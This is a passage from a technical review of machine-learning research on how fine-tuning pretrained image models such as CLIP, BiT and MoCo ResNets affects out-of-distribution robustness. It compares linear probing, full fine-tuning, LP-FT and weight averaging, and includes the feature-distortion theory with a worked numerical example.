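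The researchers then took the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every ordinary model in their comparison got wrong. The BiT model at its peak classified 10% of these correctly, or 237 images across 198 classes. Zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The researchers looked through all 237 images and found no pattern.

They suggest that pretraining on broad data exposes a model to images unlike those in the fine-tuning set, so different images are difficult for it. But the 237 images make up less than half a percent of the test set, and unusual mistakes do not guarantee effective robustness. CLIP with a head trained on ImageNet has almost no effective robustness, yet its predictions differ more from those of ordinary models than ordinary models' predictions differ from each other.

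### Remedies that did not work

If fine-tuning erodes robustness by making the model forget its pretraining, then reducing the forgetting should preserve the robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a replay buffer, a standard way to reduce forgetting by mixing the old training data into the new.

A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had 69% accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning and 39% after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which stopped when the model reached 92% on CIFAR-10. In the replay runs, the network kept its ImageNet head, gained a second head for CIFAR-10, and trained on both datasets at once, with 1, 10 or 100 ImageNet batches for each CIFAR-10 batch. It finished with 63% on ImageNet. Replay prevented most of the forgetting, but effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 fell just as it had without replay.

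They tried three other remedies:

- Keeping the pretrained head. Each CIFAR-10 class corresponds to several ImageNet classes ("dog" to the various breeds), so the researchers could train on CIFAR-10 without replacing the ImageNet head. This did not help, with or without replay.
- Penalising changes to the pretrained head. A small penalty did not preserve robustness, and a large one kept the model from reaching high accuracy. In the inference experiments of Utama and colleagues, a similar penalty recovered most of the loss on HANS, but it applied to the whole network.
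- Phasing out easy images. The model started on all of CIFAR-10 and finished on only the hardest 1,000 to 10,000 images. Effective robustness at high accuracy did not improve.

The replay result is good evidence against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, in which a model loses effective robustness because it loses its ability on the pretraining data. But the result comes from one small network and one pair of datasets. The new head could also have ignored whatever general features the replay preserved, so that the model kept the ability but didn't use it for CIFAR-10.

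The frozen BiT models are stronger evidence on this point. Their features did not change during training, so they could not have forgotten anything, yet their effective robustness still rose and fell. The cause must be how the head used the features. As the head fits the fine-tuning data more closely, it may put more weight on features that work well on ImageNet but less well elsewhere. This would be learning shortcuts in a broad sense, but the study includes no test for a particular shortcut, so this explanation is a guess.

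It's also possible that the model lost little. OOD accuracy rose throughout fine-tuning, and the final model was more accurate on both test sets than the model at its peak robustness.

### Which property of the pretraining data carries through

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested whether a model's robustness after fine-tuning depends on how many images it saw in pretraining, how varied they were, what they showed or how people labelled them, changing one factor at a time. They fine-tuned models on iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, and tested them on photographs from other cameras. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. On this task, models pretrained on ImageNet do better at new locations than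 models trained from scratch that do equally well at the old ones.

The amount of pretraining data had the largest effect. The line dropped as the researchers shrank the pretraining set, but pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, still gave a clear gain over training from scratch. The gain disappeared at 5,000 images.

The detail of the labels had the second-largest effect on robustness. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered robustness slightly, and merging them into 85 or 37 made no further difference. Robustness dropped again at 17 classes. Even models pretrained with five classes were more robust than models trained from scratch.

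The content of the pretraining images mattered little. Models pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were as robust on animal photographs as models pretrained only on its animals, although their F1 scores were slightly lower. Spreading the same number of images over more classes made no difference, and neither did taking each class's images from fewer subclasses. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped much less than pretraining on photographs, but 150,000 images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as the same number of photographs.

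Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models, which were pretrained on 400 million images, and these fell on the same line as the models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. CLIP's training method also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but it suggests that the gains from more pretraining data on iWildCam stop somewhere below the size of ImageNet or not far above it.

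These results appear to conflict with those of Andreassen and colleagues, since the advantage on iWildCam survives to the end of fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues checked this by comparing each model at every epoch with the line for fully fine-tuned, pretrained models, and found no trend. Because that baseline isn't made of ordinary models, the check shows that pretrained models stay on their own higher line as they train, but not whether they were further above it at some point before fine-tuning.

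iWildCam may also be unusual. On FMoW, the satellite-image benchmark, pretrained models and models trained from scratch do not separate into two lines after fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues also tried pairs of domains from DomainNet, which has the same classes in several visual styles, and found a clear separation only when models trained on infographics and were tested on sketches. There the labels mattered much more, and merging ImageNet into 232 classes removed most of the benefit. Why pretraining helps on some shifts and not others is an open question.

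### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Zero-shot CLIP has unusually high effective robustness. It differs from ordinary classifiers in the number and source of its training images, its captions, its loss and its use of text prompts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

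To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on these images and their text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks were about equally robust for their accuracy, and far less so than OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the network OpenAI's pretrained text encoder made it more accurate but no more robust.

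They then removed language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the OOD tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full dataset, and its effective robustness was similar. The model was still robust after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning does less harm when its data come from the same broad source as the pretraining data.

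Neither prompts nor the loss explained much of CLIP's robustness. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have the same effect. Models pretrained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size by citing earlier work, including that of Taori and colleagues, in which training on random subsets of the same data changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution.

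This is compatible with the finding that quantity matters on iWildCam. Training on more images from the ImageNet distribution moves a model along the ImageNet line, while pretraining on more images from another distribution can move it off that line, as Andreassen and colleagues also found with fractions of JFT.

### A second in-distribution test

All of these results use accuracy on one ID test set to predict how well a model will do under a shift. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this is unfair when models were trained on different data. ImageNet is the ID test for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for a CLIP model trained on YFCC. The CLIP model scores lower on ImageNet than it would on data like its own, so the baseline underpredicts its accuracy under the shift and the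 model looks robust.

Changing the in-distribution (ID) test can reverse which models appear more robust. With ImageNet as the ID test, YFCC models have higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. With held-out YFCC images as the ID test, the ImageNet models mostly have higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y, which turns the line into a plane:

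β(x, y) = logit⁻¹(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

They applied this to CLIP models trained on YFCC or on LAION-15M, another set of captioned web images. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. They fitted the baselines to all the models in each comparison, including mixtures, so ImageNet models can score below zero.

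| Models | One ID test | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, compared with YFCC | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| CLIP trained on YFCC, zero-shot | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| CLIP trained on YFCC, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| ImageNet models, compared with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, zero-shot | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.29 | 2.01 |

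When the regression uses one ID test, the YFCC models lead the ImageNet models by about 4.2 points and the LAION models lead by 11. Adding a second ID test reduces the YFCC lead to 0.7 points and eliminates the LAION lead. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because adding a variable to a regression always makes the fit to the same models at least as good. However, the researchers also tested downloaded CLIP models that were not used in the fit, and the average lead of those trained on LAION fell from 22.59 points to 1.30.

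When measured with one ID test set, the LAION models lost over seven points of effective robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet. When measured with two, they gained slightly, though most of the gain came from ImageNet Sketch and the models varied. For the YFCC models, using two test sets reduced the measured drop from about 3.6 points to about 1. Much of the apparent erosion could therefore come from a change in which test set counts as ID. Before fine-tuning, ImageNet is out-of-distribution for the model, so its ImageNet accuracy understates its ability. Fine-tuning makes ImageNet ID, which removes the apparent robustness advantage created by this mismatch.

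The same could be true of the curves for BiT. Shi and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 2.58 points on variants of CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution test set, and 0.04 points when they added ImageNet as a second. Nobody outside Google can run this check on models pretrained on JFT, because it needs a test set drawn from the pretraining data.

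Using the second test set can hide forgetting. If fine-tuning makes a model worse on images like those in its pretraining set, the plane also predicts a lower OOD accuracy, so the model could forget a good deal without losing any effective robustness by this measure. Users may also want to know whether one of two models that do equally well on their own data will do better elsewhere, and the original measure shows this. In that sense, CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models is real, whatever its cause.

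## Full fine-tuning against linear probing on ten distribution shifts

Most of Andreassen and colleagues' evidence comes from models with frozen features, so it leaves open how much harm fine-tuning does when it changes the features too. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They trained the same pretrained models with linear probing, with full fine-tuning from a random head, and with LP-FT, which is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning from the probed head.

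They used six training datasets with ten OOD tests between them:

- CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 and STL as tests. STL is another set of small photographs, and shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes.
- Living-17 and Entity-30, which consist of ImageNet photographs. The training and test images of a class show different subtypes. For example, the "bear" class has black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the test.
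- DomainNet, with sketches for training and photographs, clip art and paintings of the same 40 classes for testing.
- FMoW, with satellite images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for testing.
- ImageNet, with ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A as tests.

The researchers started from CLIP models for DomainNet and ImageNet, and from ResNet-50 networks pretrained with versions of MoCo for the other datasets. MoCo trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image. They chose learning rates and stopping points by in-distribution accuracy and used the out-of-distribution data only for testing.

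| Accuracy | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| OOD, average of ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
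| ImageNet, average of four shifts | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

On average, full fine-tuning was about two points better than linear probing on in-distribution data and seven points worse on out-of-distribution data. It beat linear probing on only two of the ten shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 (71.5% against 69.7% on the latter). Both are new test sets collected to match the originals, so a change to the features that helps on the original images usually helps on the new ones too.

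Three shifts account for most of the seven-point gap. Linear probing led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but by an average of only 1.2 points on the other seven. All three comparisons used CLIP models. The pretrained model also mattered on Living-17, where linear probing led by 4 points with MoCo, by 11 with a CLIP ResNet-50 and by 6 with a larger CLIP model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to hurt CLIP models more, although the researchers did not test CLIP on every dataset.

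LP-FT had the best average accuracy on both ID and OOD data, but not the best result on every dataset. On FMoW, its ID test accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for full fine-tuning. On Entity-30, its OOD accuracy was slightly below that of linear probing, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

Full fine-tuning kept part of the benefit of pretraining. On Living-17, a network trained from scratch gets 58.2% OOD accuracy, about 20 points less than the fully fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning did lose some of the accuracy that the same pretrained features give when they stay frozen.

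### How fine-tuning distorts features

To explain the gap, Kumar and colleagues analysed a network with two layers and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = v · Bx

The matrix B turns an input x with d numbers into k features, and the head v combines these into a prediction. The true answers have the same form, y = v\* · B\*x. Pretraining has produced features B₀ close to the ideal B\*. The rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, and Y holds their answers. The training inputs span a subspace S smaller than the whole input space, and OOD inputs can lie partly or wholly outside S.

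Full fine-tuning reduces the squared error L = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖² by changing both v and B. The gradient for B is

∇L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

This expression ends in X, so each row of an update to B is a linear combination of training inputs. If an input u is orthogonal to all of them, then Xu = 0 and the update does not change Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data but not those of inputs orthogonal to it. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

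Distortion would be harmless if one head could suit both the changed and the unchanged features, but the head and the features change together. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant, where v is the head and B is the feature weights. If the head moves far from its starting point, the features must therefore change too.

In the logistic regression that Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied, fine-tuning could not erase anything outside the range of its data. Here too, features outside that range stay unchanged, but every input uses the same head, which fine-tuning adjusts to the features that have changed.

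### A worked example

An example with two input numbers and a single feature shows the effect. The true rule is to add the two numbers, so the correct weights are w = (1, 1). The pretrained feature is already perfect, with B = (1, 1). The only training example is x = (1, 0), with the answer 1. The out-of-distribution test input is (0, 1), whose correct answer is also 1.

The model predicts v × B₁ for the training example and v × B₂ for the OOD test input. The training example has a zero in the second position, so B₂ stays at 1 during fine-tuning, and the OOD prediction is v.

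Linear probing keeps B₁ at 1, so v × 1 must equal 1. This gives v = 1 and correct predictions on the OOD test.

Full fine-tuning changes both v and B₁ but keeps v² − B₁² constant. If the head starts at v = 0, that constant is −1. Training ends when v × B₁ = 1, and substituting B₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.786 and B₁ = 1.272. The model fits the training example perfectly but predicts 0.786 for (0, 1).

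| Starting head v | Final v | Final B₁ | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
| 0.9 | 0.954 | 1.049 | 1 | 0.954 |
| 1 (the probed head) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1 | 1.817 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly, and they differ on the OOD test only because their heads were initialized differently. The row with v = 1 is LP-FT, where the probed head already fits the training example, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes no weights.

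Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the OOD prediction never passes through the right answer during training. When v starts at 0, the prediction climbs from 0 towards 0.786, so stopping early would make it worse. When v starts at 2, it falls from 2 to 1.82.

Fine-tuning leaves the feature for (0, 1) unchanged, so the damage is not forgetting in the usual sense. The error is only in the head, and refitting the head on suitable data would fix it. Retraining only the last layer of a fine-tuned model relies on the same idea.

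### The lower bound on OOD error

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, a lower limit on the OOD error of full fine-tuning in the two-layer linear model:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here w\* is the vector of correct weights on the input, k is the number of features, R₀ is the set of input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and S⊥ contains the directions at right angles to the training data. Four quantities determine the limit:

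- φ measures how far the head starts from the ideal head, with φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|. A random head or a head of zeros usually starts far away.
- ε measures the error in the pretrained features. It is zero if they are perfect.
- cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) measures how far the directions in R₀ extend outside the training data. It is zero if one of them lies entirely within S.
- σ_min(Σ) measures how much the OOD data vary in the direction in which they vary least. It is zero if there is some direction in which they never vary.

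The proof uses the fact that features outside S never change, so the model can be right there only if the head comes close to v\*. If the head starts far from v\*, it has to move a long way, which also changes the features inside S and makes the predictions there wrong. In the example above, moving the head from 0 to the correct value of 1 would bring B₁ to √2, and the model would then predict 1.41 for its own training example. The argument applies at every moment of training and in the limit, so early stopping cannot avoid the problem.

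The limit is informative only when the pretrained features are good, because ε is subtracted. Worse features don't always mean a larger error, since the errors from pretraining and from fine-tuning can cancel. If B had started at (1, 1.3) in the example, linear probing would predict 1.3 for (0, 1), while fine-tuning from v = 0 would predict 0.786 × 1.3, or 1.02, which is closer to the correct value. The proof shows only that there are errors in some directions outside the training data, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that there are errors in all of them.

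They also prove, in the same setting, that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes vanishingly small compared with that of full fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, they prove that full fine-tuning has the lower ID error, because it can adjust the features to fit the task, while linear probing trains only a new head.

Their proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone already has no OOD error. For imperfect features, the evidence for LP-FT is experimental, and the results are mixed. For example, LP-FT does not work well on models pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images.

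### Checks on real networks

Real networks are not linear, so Kumar and colleagues tested several consequences of the theory.

They first gave full fine-tuning an unfair advantage by choosing its learning rate and stopping point on the OOD test data itself. Its average OOD accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% that linear probing reached when tuned the same way. The ranking of the two methods changed on only one shift, FMoW, where fine-tuning reached 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning's lower OOD accuracy is not simply due to too much training.

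They then measured how far the features moved, using the Euclidean distance between each image's feature vector before and after training. On Living-17, the average distance under full fine-tuning was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. ID features also moved further in every other comparison except full fine-tuning on FMoW.

The direction of this difference fits the theory, but its size fits less well. In the linear model, the features of inputs outside the training data do not move at all, whereas on Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. This isn't surprising, since the images in the two sets have a lot in common and an update for one set affects the other. But it means that the theory's clean split between ID and OOD features is at best a rough description of a ResNet-50.

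The prediction for LP-FT held up better. On Living-17, its features moved by 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, nearly 20 times less than under full fine-tuning. On the other datasets, ID features moved less by a factor ranging from about 9 on FMoW to about 1,000 on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT matched the ID accuracy of full fine-tuning while moving features about 30 times less, so most of the movement under full fine-tuning was unnecessary for the task.

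The theory also implies that linear probing should lose its advantage when the pretrained features are poor. To test this, the researchers repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older MoCo model whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Both methods did worse than before, and the order reversed:

| Living-17, older MoCo model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 96% | 71% |
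| Linear probing | 92% | 66% |

LP-FT often raises ID accuracy as well, so its OOD gains could come from a generally better model. Kumar and colleagues checked this by comparing CIFAR-10 models at earlier points in training, when both methods had 97.2% ID accuracy. At those points, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%. Most of the gain on that shift is therefore effective robustness.

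If distortion comes from a poor starting head, other ways of limiting changes to the features should help too. On Living-17 they did, but less than LP-FT did. Full fine-tuning scored 77.7% OOD in this comparison. A learning rate ten times higher for the head raised this to 80.4%, and a penalty for moving the other weights away from their pretrained values raised it to 80.0%. Training a second network alongside the frozen one gave 81.0% but lowered ID accuracy by 1.6 points. LP-FT scored 82.6% and also had the highest ID accuracy of all the methods. At about the same time, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

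### The size of the probed head

Kumar and colleagues argue that LP-FT works because the probed head is close to optimal. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) argue that it also works because the probed head has a much larger norm than a random one.

Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a method that approximates a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. They approximate fine-tuning by one pass over the training data and write the resulting changes as

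change in features of x = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

change in output for x = η Σᵢ [ P(x, xᵢ) + V₀ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ ] δᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, now a matrix with a row for each class, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label of training example i and the model's predicted probabilities. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much training on xᵢ moves the features of x, and P is the part of the output change that comes from updating the head alone.

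A more accurate head makes δᵢ smaller, so the features move less, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues. The new point is that the size of the head also matters, because V₀ appears once in the first formula and twice in the second. If the head is twice as large, a training step moves the features twice as far, but that movement changes the output four times as much. The features therefore need to move only half as far to change the output by a given amount.

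Linear probing greatly increases the norm of the head (the overall size of its weights). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in its correct answers, and when the features are frozen, only the head can make it more confident. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments with RoBERTa-base on RTE, a small two-label inference dataset, the head's norm was 0.78 before training, 0.78 after full fine-tuning, and 31.0 after linear probing.

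To separate the effect of the head's size from that of its accuracy, they multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. A larger head almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether it was random or probed. At the same size, the probed head still led to smaller changes than the random one, so size and accuracy both seem to matter.

On RTE, the features moved less under LP-FT than under full fine-tuning, even though the probed head got only 57.7% of the test examples right, where guessing would get about half. The head's accuracy alone is therefore hard to credit for the smaller movement. LP-FT was only slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning (76.8% against 74.7%), and the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the fine-tuned model's score (3.0 points).

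A larger head can be worse. In the worked example, starting the head at 2 instead of 0 led to a larger feature change and a larger OOD error. That example is a regression problem, where the output has to equal a particular number, so an oversized head gives the wrong output. In classification, multiplying the head and its bias by the same positive number changes the model's confidence but not the predicted class.

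That confidence can be too high. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points.

Tomihari and Sato's analysis relies on the NTK approximation, which holds best when the weights change little, and one pass over the data is less training than most fine-tuning involves. Their experiments cover only language tasks.

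### Shortcuts in the probed head

Feature distortion concerns how much the features change, not which of them the head uses. The linear theory assumes that the ideal head also works on OOD inputs and that linear probing can find it. If the training data contain a shortcut, linear probing may produce a head that uses the wrong features, and LP-FT will then keep using them.

For example, suppose a pretrained model represents both the shape of an animal and the ground beneath it, and the ground signal is twice as strong. A cow on grass has the features (1, 2), for shape and ground, and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent on the head alone, starting from zero, reaches v = (0.2, 0.4), which fits the training example exactly, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A cow on sand has the features (1, −2), so the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Fine-tuning from this head changes nothing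 because the training error is already zero, so the features stay undistorted but the model still relies on the ground.

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, studied this problem in terms of simplicity bias, neural networks' tendency to rely on simple cues even when more complex ones are more useful. They joined CIFAR-10 photographs to handwritten digits so that, for example, most birds came with a "2". The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They tested the models on images with random digits, where a model that relies on the digit will fail. Linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT were all susceptible to the shortcut.

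They tried three changes to the linear probing stage of LP-FT:

- disturbing the features in ways that make the head less certain
- training the head to give the same prediction when its input changes slightly in the most damaging direction
- averaging the weights of several heads

These reduced reliance on the digit in the artificial images and somewhat improved results on real datasets. The case with 100% agreement is the hardest because the training data contains no evidence that the digit is the wrong cue.

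Trivedi and colleagues also compared the ordinary methods on three of Kumar and colleagues' datasets. Their results on Living-17 and DomainNet were similar to Kumar and colleagues', with linear probing and LP-FT far more accurate than full fine-tuning on OOD data. On DomainNet, linear probing reached 80.1% and full fine-tuning 45.2%, an even wider gap than Kumar and colleagues found.

In the CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both STL and CIFAR-10.1, by 7.7 points on one and 3.5 on the other, and it beat LP-FT on one of them. Kumar and colleagues found linear probing ahead on STL by 2.7 points, although both studies started from a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The ranking on STL therefore seems to depend on training details, and a lead of a few points on a single shift is weak evidence for either method.

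The similarity between the features before and after training may help explain this. Trivedi and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of features have the same structure.

| CKA with the pretrained features | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

On DomainNet and Living-17, LP-FT did well while hardly changing the features, though it needed very small learning rates to keep the model close to the probed head. On CIFAR-10, the features changed a lot even under LP-FT, and full fine-tuning was the best method on most measures, including accuracy on corrupted images (74.3% against 69.2% for LP-FT). CIFAR-10 images are much smaller and blurrier than the ImageNet photographs used for pretraining, so the features may have to change substantially.

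### When full fine-tuning does better

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest contrary result. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k on one DomainNet style at a time, such as sketches, and tested it on the other styles. They compared seven methods, including full fine-tuning, linear probing and LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small update to some of them. They report that full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution robustness, at 73% ± 2%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61% ± 5%.

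All the methods except linear probing had similar scores. Tomihari and Sato's analysis may explain why LoRA scored close to full fine-tuning. They show that, in a linear model, LoRA trains in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning, except that the effect of feature updates is scaled by a constant.

Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet, where linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 24 points. The disagreement most likely comes from the pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, whose pretraining images included both photographs and sketch-like pictures, whereas ImageNet-21k consists mainly of photographs. They had warned that features pretrained on ImageNet alone are poor on DomainNet and that linear probing would not necessarily win with such features. ImageNet-21k is larger than the version of ImageNet they had in mind, but it has the same bias towards photographs.

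The amount of fine-tuning data also differs. Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 sketches from a cleaned set of 40 classes, and full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing even on ID sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). They suggest this was because the training set was small. Li and colleagues drew on the full collection of 586,575 images. But size alone is a poor explanation, because linear probing also did better than full fine-tuning on three of the four ImageNet shifts, where there were over a million training images.

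Li and colleagues also report the peak OOD score during training, which requires using the OOD data to choose when to stop. This choice is unlikely to explain the reversal, because when Kumar and colleagues allowed the same kind of choice on DomainNet, full fine-tuning rose only to 59.4%, compared with 79.9% for linear probing.

Li and colleagues also found lower OOD robustness in models trained on photographs (64%) than in models trained on infographics (73%) or quick line drawings (72%), which they attribute to photographs being closest to the pretraining data. The choice of test sets could also explain the gap, since a model trained on photographs is tested only on the harder, non-photographic styles, while every other model is also tested on photographs. A score of 72% is surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned only on crude drawings, so the comparison between methods is probably more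 reliable than the absolute numbers.

The tradeoff in the paper's title concerns a different kind of robustness, adversarial robustness, which is resistance to images with tiny changes designed to fool the model. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday object photographs, adversarial robustness rose to about 25% in the first 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy stayed near 90%. OOD robustness rose and then levelled off, declining only slightly at the end. Studies that each measured a different kind of robustness could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning erodes it.

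Together with the results from the older MoCo model, these results suggest that linear probing should beat full fine-tuning OOD when the pretrained features already separate the classes in the new setting and the shift is large. Full fine-tuning should do better when the features are a poor match for the task or the OOD data closely resemble the training data. LP-FT should be the better choice when the features are good but need some adjustment, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

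It is harder to tell in advance which case applies. If linear probing falls far behind full fine-tuning on ID data, the features may need to change. With the older MoCo model, linear probing was 4 points behind on ID data and 5 points behind OOD. But in Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it was 5.5 points behind on ID data and still ahead on STL. A small labelled sample from the new setting would be a more reliable guide than any ID score.

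## CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and averaged with its starting weights

LP-FT limits the damage from fine-tuning by starting from a better head. Wortsman and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, then averaged the resulting weights with its starting weights. They call this WiSE-FT ("weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning"). Their main model was CLIP's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that splits each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on the five usual OOD test sets for ImageNet models.

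### How CLIP classifies before fine-tuning

Zero-shot CLIP uses its caption vectors as a head. Let g(x) be the image encoder's vector for a photograph x, and h(s_j) the text encoder's vector for the caption of class j, such as "a photo of a lemon". With the caption vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W₀, the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes are

f(x) = g(x)ᵀ W₀, where column j of W₀ is h(s_j)

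To gain some accuracy, the researchers average the vectors of several captions for each class.

Fine-tuning can start from W₀ instead of a random head. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models then have matching sets of weights, so they can be averaged.

### Accuracy before and after

| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
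| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Head fine-tuned, features frozen | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot and fully fine-tuned, averaged half and half | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the five distribution shifts by 4.8 points. Accuracy fell by 12 points on ImageNet-A and by 9 on ImageNet-R, but rose by 6 on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. The averaged model was more accurate than both the starting model and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on all five shifts.

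Training only the head lowered accuracy on the shifts by 0.8 points, so about four of the 4.8 points lost come from changing the encoder. That fits Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion. In their theory, the distortion comes from a poor starting head, but here the head already classified three quarters of ImageNet correctly, so a decent starting head evidently isn't enough to prevent it. Training the head alone still raised ImageNet accuracy by 8.6 points, so the starting head was some way from the best one for ImageNet and had room to move and change the features as it did.

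### A loss that ImageNet accuracy does not reveal

The size of the loss depends heavily on training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten epochs each, one with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the other with 3 × 10⁻⁶. Their accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the distribution shifts.

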